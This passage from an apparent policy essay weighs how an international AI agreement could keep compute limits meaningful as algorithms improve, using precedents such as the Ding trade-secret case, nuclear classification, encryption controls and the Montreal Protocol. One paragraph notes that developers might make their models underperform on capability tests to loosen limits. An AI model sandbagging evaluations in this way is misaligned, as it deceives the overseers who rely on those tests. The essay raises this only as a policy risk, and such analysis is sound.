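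Four months is probably too short to be typical. Secrets that competitors never discovered don't appear in such comparisons, and few outsiders have the engineers and chips of DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

Secrets can also leak or be stolen. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that if leading laboratories kept their methods secret, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier. That would delay outsiders at first but give no lasting assurance. Scher also doubts that companies can keep out well-resourced state hackers. A training method can be harder to protect than a model's weights, since someone may be able to explain its key idea in a conversation.

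### Prosecuting theft

Trade-secret law backs up voluntary secrecy with penalties. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, is valuable because others don't know it, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The US Economic Espionage Act makes stealing such information a crime. But the law doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same method, and the owner can still publish it.

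The best-known AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied confidential files to a personal account. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the files included more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding also founded a company in China, which said in a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

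A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced on the remaining counts to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding, who is appealing (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

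A year in prison may deter an engineer with a good career, but it is less likely to deter someone whom a foreign government has promised money and protection. The case also shows how slowly the law works. Ding kept copying files for almost a year, and the verdict came more than three and a half years after the first upload. The files he took would mainly help someone build a cluster of thousands of chips, so a state with a few hundred would gain little from them. One prosecution cannot show how often theft succeeds, because undetected thefts never reach court.

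### Export controls and foreign staff

Export-control law lets a government restrict sharing that both sides want. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so an employer may need a licence from the Commerce Department to share it with foreign staff. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could use this "deemed export" rule to contain restricted AI research.

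The rule has two large gaps. It doesn't cover information that is already public, so a company can avoid it by publishing. It also exempts permanent residents. Ding became one in 2021, a year before the copying began, so Google would not have needed a licence to show him the files.

A government could close the second gap by excluding more foreigners from sensitive work, but some would then take their skills elsewhere. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen lost his US security clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

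Barnett raises a similar problem for an AI agreement. If members restrict research at home, some researchers may move to states that refuse to cooperate. Scher and colleagues point to the opposite approach, which governments took after the Soviet Union collapsed. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their expertise. A ban on frontier research would put thousands of highly paid people out of work, and paying them to do something else would cost far less than the industry they had left.

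### Classification: the nuclear precedent

The strictest existing controls on research cover nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private work, unless the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A 1951 law also lets the government bar inventors from publishing or using inventions that affect national security.

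These rules did not keep the bomb from other states. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies, and eight other countries have built one since. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may still have helped keep nuclear weapons from groups other than states, since there is no widely reported case of such a group obtaining one. It is hard to say how much secrecy helped, because such a group would also need enriched uranium or plutonium. The basic science of the bomb was public before the war, but turning it into a weapon took a large industrial effort.

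A court tested the rules in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but a newspaper then printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article suggests that a determined outsider can reconstruct a secret from public information. Even so, no terrorist group has built a hydrogen bomb, which takes far more than knowing how one works.

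Classifying AI research would be harder to defend in American courts. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat it as a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids speech in advance. The Supreme Court allows this only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge in the *Progressive* case could point to the known power of hydrogen bombs. When Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, nothing comparable had demonstrated the danger of AI, and a court might not find a forecast of that danger sufficient.

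Leaks are also hard to prosecute because the evidence in a trial can reveal more secrets, so officials often discipline leakers privately. A government that classified a small idea for training models with less compute might have to confirm in open court that the idea worked.

### Cryptography: a control that failed

The US government also tried to restrict strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable even to intelligence agencies. It classed much encryption technology as military equipment until 1996, and over the decades it put secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents. Academic researchers published powerful methods anyway in the 1970s.

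In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated for about three years and then closed the case without charges. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the government's licensing rules violated the right to free speech, and a district court agreed that software code can be speech. In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to less restrictive rules, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits.

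The controls on encryption failed partly because anyone could copy an encryption program for free and run it on any computer. Foreign mathematicians could also invent such programs, and banks and online shops needed them. Governments had no scarce material to control once the method was public.

A method for training AI with less compute is as easy to copy as an encryption program, but it is useless without chips, just as a bomb design is useless without uranium. Secrecy about these methods could therefore work reasonably well while training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips. As better algorithms reduce that number, the methods become more like encryption programs, which almost anyone with a copy can use.

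### A ban on research

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban research rather than only keep it secret, so that better algorithms do not undo the limits on compute. The ban would cover methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, ways of training a dangerous model outside monitored facilities, and work on designing and making better AI chips. More efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide because they would use less electricity.

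Members would send representatives to a Research Controls division, which would sort restricted work into *controlled* research, which governments would monitor, and *prohibited* research, which they would have to prevent. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban covers so many activities because a company in one country could otherwise hire someone in a second to run experiments on chips in a third. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

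The draft agreement also includes a whitelist of training techniques. A member that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would have to use only techniques on the list and show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it started.

The whitelist helps because a secret discovery is much less useful if its owner cannot use it on a large cluster. A group might invent a better method on a dozen hidden chips, but training a powerful model with that method would usually require a large data centre, where inspectors would be looking for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable, although it cannot detect a method that someone both develops and uses on hidden chips.

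Data is harder to check than code. In the pre-training experiment described earlier, newer text saved more compute than newer recipes did, so a list of approved algorithms alone would miss much of the progress. Scher suggests limiting AI-written training data or the subjects the data may cover, but notes that inspectors would need better tools to confirm which data a model was trained on.

None of this binds a state outside the agreement. Its researchers could continue working, and its data centres would have no inspectors. The ban would affect it mainly by cutting off new methods from members, and the effect would be smaller if the outsider had strong researchers of its own.

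### How many people a ban would have to cover

A research ban is easier to verify if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models and got 2,708, with individual reports naming between 168 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2) and 1,135 (Google's Gemini 1.5). They raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. Their other estimates vary depending on who is counted.

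| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory would trust to develop a frontier model | Fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

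Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many. But the estimate counts only people who already have the skills, and a state that wanted its own programme could train more over several years. Even a group that small would be a problem for preventing leaks, since a single employee gave Pakistan its centrifuge designs.

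Under Article IX of the draft, each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could observe. They would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If several leading researchers disappeared from public life without explanation, that would be a warning sign of a secret programme.

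Article X would protect whistleblowers by voiding any contract that forbids employees to report violations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher suggests paying them as well, following an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Members could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, if the agreement's Executive Council approved by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention has included an equivalent right for decades, but no member has ever used it.

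Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the most promising for finding secret projects. The greatest difficulty is finding hidden data centres, because many past innovations took only a handful of chips to develop and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Later stages of a project need more chips, so they would be easier to detect.

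Most people obey the law even when they are unlikely to be caught, and investors would leave a field that had become illegal. Scher guesses that research on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Suppose effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion. If the compute needed had been falling 3-fold a year, closing a hundredfold gap would take about 42 years instead of four. If researchers had been duplicating each other's work, so that a tenth of the effort produced a third of the progress, closing the gap would take about 13 years. Both figures assume the outsider relies on the same research as everyone else. An outsider that hired researchers the members had put out of work could close the gap much sooner.

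### Objections

The first objection is that governments should not forbid people to think or write about a subject. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. That defense will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off or controllable. A coalition worried only about hacking or biological weapons would have a weaker case for such a broad ban.

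American law may leave more room for restrictions on models than on papers. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights. They also expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Such a system could stop companies from publishing models whose outputs outsiders would use to train their own, though it would not stop methods from spreading.

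A ban could also harm safety research, because the same work often makes models both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but officials would still have to judge in advance which results might increase a model's general abilities, and Scher admits that predicting the effects of research is difficult. Secrecy would also prevent independent scientists from finding flaws in the methods.

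Ordinary users would also be worse off, because the research that makes training cheaper also makes AI services cheaper. The ban on better chip designs would keep electricity use higher than necessary. Scher and colleagues want members to keep using existing models, which limits the harm to users but does not remove it.

The objection with the most historical support is that governments would abuse these powers. An agency that tracks researchers, reads their code and questions them about their work could easily turn to silencing critics. Scher lists political repression, surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research among the major risks. He suggests automated code review that reports only possible violations, with humans reading the code only when necessary. Scher and colleagues add that uncontrolled development is more dangerous to liberty, because a superintelligence could give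 a handful of people unrivalled power.

That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is, and it doesn't account well for people who already live under authoritarian governments. The draft relies on the researcher's own state to prevent misconduct in interviews, but for a Chinese dissident who works on AI, that state may be the threat. Whistleblower channels outside the country would help, and they are among the least intrusive measures on Scher's list.

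### When AI systems do the research

Tracking researchers makes sense only while people do the research. An AI system that could replace them would contain much of their know-how, and anyone who copied the system could do the research without recruiting researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research. Companies could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers' discoveries would make the next systems better at research. Forethought estimates that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, based on past data on how much extra research effort each improvement has required. AI could then become far more capable within months without more chips, and limits on training compute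 would quickly become outdated.

This might not happen, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and each new model takes time to train. Forethought thinks better algorithms could shorten both the testing and the training. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute limits their research, and published estimates disagree.

That limit would matter a great deal to an outsider with few chips. Suppose a state with 325 H100s stole an AI model that could work as a researcher, and each copy kept one chip busy. The state could run 325 copies, more than the 199 contributors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report, but it would have no chips left for their experiments. It might instead run about 160 copies and use the other chips for experiments. That would still be a large gain, because a small state would find it hard to hire even a few dozen skilled human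 researchers.

Companies have moved quickly towards such systems. In a draft published in late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up progress towards superintelligence much. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. In June 2026, Scher reported that leading companies were working to automate their own engineers and researchers, although people remained important. He expected AI systems to take on substantially more of the work within several years, and to do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

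Interviews and whistleblowers would then reveal much less, because a secret project might rely on software and employ only a few people who could defect or seek asylum. One advantage, according to Scher, is that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. But inspectors would have to check chips that run models as well as chips that train them, and running a model takes so few chips that inspectors would need to find almost every cluster.

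A coalition could instead try to prevent models from learning to do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require models to score low on tests of research skill. The tests are a weak safeguard, because testers cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Companies would also resist, since writing code is among the most profitable uses of AI.

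The timing of an agreement therefore matters. Members can agree not to build an automated researcher if no one has built one when the coalition forms, but otherwise they would have to keep every copy from outsiders.

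## How can an agreement adjust its limits as compute needs fall?

Secrecy and research bans can slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but they probably can't stop it. An agreement that limits compute therefore has to keep revising its limits, and its members must decide who may change them and how quickly.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and nobody changes the number. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit produces a model that would have taken *g*^*t* times as much compute at the start. At a 10-fold fall, the largest legal run after three years matches a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the members have to lower the limit at the same rate:

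limit after *t* years = starting limit / *g*^*t*

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need to adjust several limits at once as compute needs fall. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, and requires supervision of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. It also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and the weights of many are public. Members could not stop people from running those models, but they could try to prevent large changes to them.

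The table shows how the three main limits would have to fall.

| Limit | Yearly fall in compute needed | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (FLOP) | 3-fold | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Ban (FLOP) | 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ |
| Monitoring (FLOP) | 3-fold | 10²² | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Monitoring (FLOP) | 10-fold | 10²² | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
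| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 3-fold | 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10-fold | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

At a 10-fold fall, the ban reaches the original monitoring line in two years. At a 3-fold fall, it takes just over four.

The cluster limit has to fall too, because it determines how long a secret run would take. Scher and colleagues assume that chips in use reach half their rated speed with 8-bit numbers, so 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or 730 days. In a post explaining the limits, MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks someone might detect it.

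If the members lowered the ban to 10²³ FLOP but left the cluster limit at 16 H100s, an unsupervised cluster could reach the ban in 73 days. To keep that time at 730 days, they would have to cut the cluster limit by the same factor as the ban. The limit would then shrink to a single H100 after about 2.5 years if compute needs fell 3-fold a year, or 1.2 years if they fell 10-fold a year.

### How low the limits can go

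Each reduction in the limit gives inspectors more and smaller sites to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues suggest members might have to lower the cluster limit to eight H100-equivalents. That would offset about seven and a half months of progress if compute needs fall 3-fold a year, or three and a half months if they fall 10-fold. A server commonly holds eight H100s, so any further cut would cover a university laboratory that owns a single server. The draft gives members 120 days to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would have to repeat that search after every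 cut.

The limit would eventually reach ordinary computers. If a gaming card had a tenth of an H100's speed, the cluster limit would fall to one card after about 4.6 years if it fell 3-fold each year, or 2.2 years if it fell 10-fold. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

The monitoring line would become a problem for ordinary users sooner. MIRI set it at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If it fell 10-fold each year, it would be 10²⁰ FLOP after two years, which one H100 can perform in just over a day.

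A reader of MIRI's post raised the related objection that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence, and that governments should not adopt a plan that depends on enforcing a limit that low. If that amount is enough, no schedule of reductions would work. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and that its own limits are a gamble.

Under a less extreme assumption, lowering the limits gains some time. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unsupervised could perform a thousandth of that in two years. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, 16 chips could train the model in a two-year run started three years into the agreement. Cutting the limit to one H100 would delay that point to 4.2 years. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the point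 comes after 6.3 years with 16 chips and 8.8 years with one.

The thousandfold margin at the start accounts for most of the time in this example, and no later reduction could replace it. MIRI defends its cautious limits by comparing governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. MIRI also expected compute needs to fall further in the one to two years before an agreement could take effect.

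The ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP may not have to fall as fast as the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. Runs between the two may use only techniques on the draft's whitelist. If the whitelist didn't change after signing, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a similar model each year, apart from any gains from better data. Below 10²² FLOP, developers may use any method without approval, so the monitoring threshold has to fall by the full factor *g*. The cluster limit does too, because nobody checks which methods are used on unsupervised chips.

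### Who can change the draft's limits

A Director-General would run the agreement's technical body, which could propose changes to all of these limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member would have a veto, and the initial members would be the United States and China.

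Thirty days is fast enough, because the compute needed for a given capability drops by about 17% in that time if it falls 10-fold a year, and by about 9% if it falls 3-fold. The weakness is that if one council member afterwards refuses to approve a reduction, the old limit returns, and it permits more capable models each month.

Because changes to the agreement need consensus, a member that wants weaker compute limits can veto reductions and wait for better algorithms to make the existing limits less restrictive. Scher and colleagues consider the consensus rule a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, which would be true if the agreement limited warships or missiles.

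Members outside the council would have no vote, but they could recommend amendments and join the council's discussions if invited. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed. All members could attend a review conference every three years. In that time, compute needs would fall 27-fold if they fell 3-fold a year, and 1,000-fold if they fell 10-fold a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

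### Thresholds in European and Californian law

Existing laws set much higher thresholds, with weaker consequences for crossing them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer may still build the model but has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The company can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

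The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51* obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

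In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The European Commission has said that updates should keep the threshold singling out the most advanced models. Such a relative threshold has to rise as the leaders' training runs grow if it is to cover only them. An agreement that treats a fixed capability as dangerous has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Negotiators who copied the European wording, with its reference to the state of the art, would therefore get a rule that moves the limit in the wrong direction.

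The Commission can also act slowly despite its fast procedure. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing a report on an internal note. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold dates from 2023, and dozens of models were likely to pass it within months.

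The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model has an equivalent impact, judging by tests of its capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools. An agreement could include a similar power to deal with a model that turned out to be unexpectedly capable, but the power could be used only after someone had trained the model.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Large developers of such models must publish their safety frameworks, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents. From 2027, a state agency will review the definition each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. One reader of MIRI's post warned that a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's figure, would look extreme beside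 existing laws. The reader also thought that politicians had chosen their thresholds for feasibility rather than safety.

### How two treaties change their limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can be changed in two ways. An *adjustment* tightens the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The parties try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. An *amendment*, such as one that adds a new group of chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it.

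The parties used adjustments early. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. According to Finke, no state has ever withdrawn from the protocol.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. A member can propose a change, and the convention's Executive Council has 90 days to examine it. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. If a member does object, all the members decide. The new list takes effect 180 days after approval, so even an undisputed change can take about a year.

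The members first changed the schedules after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October. The members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal. Over 20 months, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 6-fold if it fell 3-fold a year, and more than 40-fold if it fell 10-fold a year.

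| Rule | Who can change the limit | Time until a change takes effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI agreement | The Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council by consensus | Immediate | All members |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object | Three to six months | Developers selling in the EU |
| SB 53 | The California legislature | As long as a new law takes | Frontier developers under Californian law |
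| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails | Six months after notice | All parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | The members, with no vote if nobody objects | About a year at least | All members |

The Montreal procedure is the best model for an AI agreement, because each state agrees in advance to how limits can be tightened and no single state can block a change later. During its six-month delay, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 if it falls 3-fold a year, or 3.2 if it falls 10-fold, which a reasonable safety margin could absorb. But the United States and China would be unlikely to accept majority votes on limits to their own AI industries, and the draft gives them vetoes for that reason. Cuts to chlorofluorocarbons were also easier to accept than limits on AI would be, because chemical companies were developing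 substitutes.

Finke also points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments could sign a framework convention in 1985 and agree on binding limits two years later. AI is moving too quickly for that, so Finke would impose the limits from the beginning.

### Automatic reductions

A treaty could instead contain a formula that lowers its limits every year unless the members decide otherwise, much as some governments raise tax brackets with inflation. A member that wanted a looser limit would have to win the others' agreement, and a veto would leave the reductions in place.

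The formula needs an assumed value of *g*, and estimates of *g* vary widely. If the limits are set assuming that compute needs fall 3-fold a year but they fall 10-fold, permitted capability would still grow as if compute had risen 3.3-fold each year. After three years, that would be equivalent to a 37-fold increase in compute, compared with 1,000-fold if the limits had never been reduced.

If the treaty assumes that compute needs fall 10-fold a year but they fall only 3-fold, then after three years the ban would start at 10²¹ FLOP, although 3.7 × 10²² would have been enough. Members would lose useful models and spend inspectors' time on small clusters for no gain in safety, and some might leave.

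A research ban makes it harder to choose an assumed value for *g*. If the ban works, *g* inside the coalition will be well below past rates, and a formula based on those rates would tighten the limits too fast. The default could be a cautious schedule, such as 3-fold a year, and the Director-General could use the thirty-day power if there were evidence that compute needs were falling faster. The schedule would also have to stop at some floor, because home computers are hard to monitor under any formula.

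### Capability tests

Members could also adjust the limits based on test results. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the threshold when a model reaches a given test performance with less compute than any earlier model. They reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But they think a broad set of tests could still show how much to adjust the threshold, if regulators keep a large safety margin for errors in the tests.

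Under the draft treaty, a technical body can test models trained within the limits, and the results inform decisions about whether to change those limits. The body can also order a pause in a monitored training run if the model shows worrying abilities.

However, these tests would not show how much other developers' unapproved methods have cut the compute needed, because monitored runs can use only approved methods. The technical body would learn more by testing models from outside the agreement and small models that members trained without supervision, but it could test only the models it could obtain. It would also have to estimate the compute used to train outsiders' models, and errors in such estimates have already produced some implausibly steep trend lines.

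If limits depended on test results, a developer that wanted looser limits would have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests, and one that wanted to stop competitors would have a reason to make its models do well. Fixed reductions are less accurate, but nobody can influence them this way once the treaty is in force.

### Expiry dates and relaxation conditions

A *sunset clause* ends an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. The US-Soviet START treaty of 1991, for example, ran for 15 years with the option of five-year extensions. Finke notes that expiry dates are easy to verify and have good precedents. But if companies expect an agreement to lapse, they can use its last years to prepare to expand rapidly.

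Finke focuses mainly on when governments should raise the limits again. A *relaxation condition* is a test that, once met, lets members raise the compute limit, perhaps in several steps. Finke compares seven such conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to members and whether they have worked before. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the risk best, but is harder to verify than whether a set date has passed.

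One developer's experience shows how hard it is to verify such progress. It paid people to try to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and in 3,000 hours of testing nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

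A period without serious AI incidents would be easier to check, but Finke warns that someone could cause an incident deliberately to keep the limits in place. Finke therefore recommends a two-stage agreement. The limits would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

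During those five years, however, a fixed compute limit would loosen in effect even if no one met the condition for relaxing it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, the capability permitted would grow as if training compute had risen 243-fold. If it fell 10-fold a year, the equivalent rise would be 100,000-fold. Finke recognises that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a compute limit. A relaxation condition therefore works only if the agreement also lowers its limits in the meantime.

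### Withdrawal when an outsider catches up

A member might also want to leave because a state outside the agreement is about to overtake it. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It has no right to AI infrastructure afterwards, and the remaining members may use force if it starts dangerous work.

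Those terms deter a member from leaving to race ahead, but they don't help a member that fears an outsider. Finke proposes four months' notice for that case, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

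Four months' notice is the right order of magnitude only if the limit is close to the size of a frontier training run. At the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider would need only about 130 to 325 H100s for 90 days, depending on how much of their rated speed it could use. It could install them much faster than it could build a giant data centre. Finke accepts that the notice period might have to shrink if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build, and every reduction in the limits makes it easier. A very short notice period would let members leave almost at will, so the coalition would do better to watch early for outsiders' chip purchases.

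Members might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes end its obligations after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this would likely apply if an outsider suddenly became able to develop more advanced AI than the members. The argument would be weaker if the treaty's drafters had written about that possibility, since the parties would then have foreseen it.

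Members could also respond together without dissolving the agreement. The draft does not restrict the Director-General's emergency power to lowering limits, so the power could cover a temporary increase if an outsider were about to take the lead. The United States and China would have thirty days to decide whether to continue the increase. Raising the limits would be less drastic than withdrawal, but it would start the race the agreement exists to prevent.

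### Speed and consent

Governments have good reasons to resist fast changes. A lower cluster limit can turn a lawful facility into an undeclared one as soon as it takes effect, so owners need time to comply. Scher and colleagues defend a slower process for major amendments partly because overzealous officials might otherwise impose pointless restrictions. An official who could lower the limits indefinitely would have great power over industries in countries that never voted on the decision.

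The choice also affects states that never joined. Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, and members may use force as a last resort to stop it, whoever is doing it. So when the council lowers a limit, it also lowers the point at which a non-member could face sanctions or attack, even though the non-member agreed to neither limit.

A preset schedule would reduce this problem, because every state could see years ahead which training runs the coalition would later treat as dangerous. It would also preserve more consent than emergency orders, since members would approve the whole schedule when they signed. The thirty-day power would then be needed only for surprises, such as a new method that suddenly cut compute needs tenfold. For ordinary progress, members would need a new agreement only to slow the reductions.

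## When the lag shrinks, should an agreement add members or tighten controls?

When a state outside the agreement comes close to training a dangerous model, the coalition can invite it to join, which would put its chips and researchers under the same rules as members'. Or the coalition can tighten its controls by tracking chips more closely, exporting fewer of them, putting more pressure on outsiders and lowering limits, though the lower limits would bind only members.

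A coalition can add some members and tighten some controls, but each makes the other harder. Denying a state chips gives it a grievance that makes it less willing to join, and admitting it usually means letting it have more chips.

### The case for adding members

Intelligence agencies can find the largest data centres without the host country's help. To find a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, they need import records, electricity bills and the right to enter, which usually only the local government can provide. The fewer chips it takes to build a dangerous model, the more the coalition depends on that government's consent.

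Pressure from outside also gives a state a reason to build its own supply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Trump saying that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China is developing its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind. Few other states could build a chip industry, so this argument applies mainly to China and the states it might supply.

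Membership can also give a state something to lose. In the 1970s, the United States stopped nuclear work in South Korea and Taiwan partly because both depended on its protection. A state that relies on the coalition for computing power would have a similar reason to comply.

### The case for tighter controls

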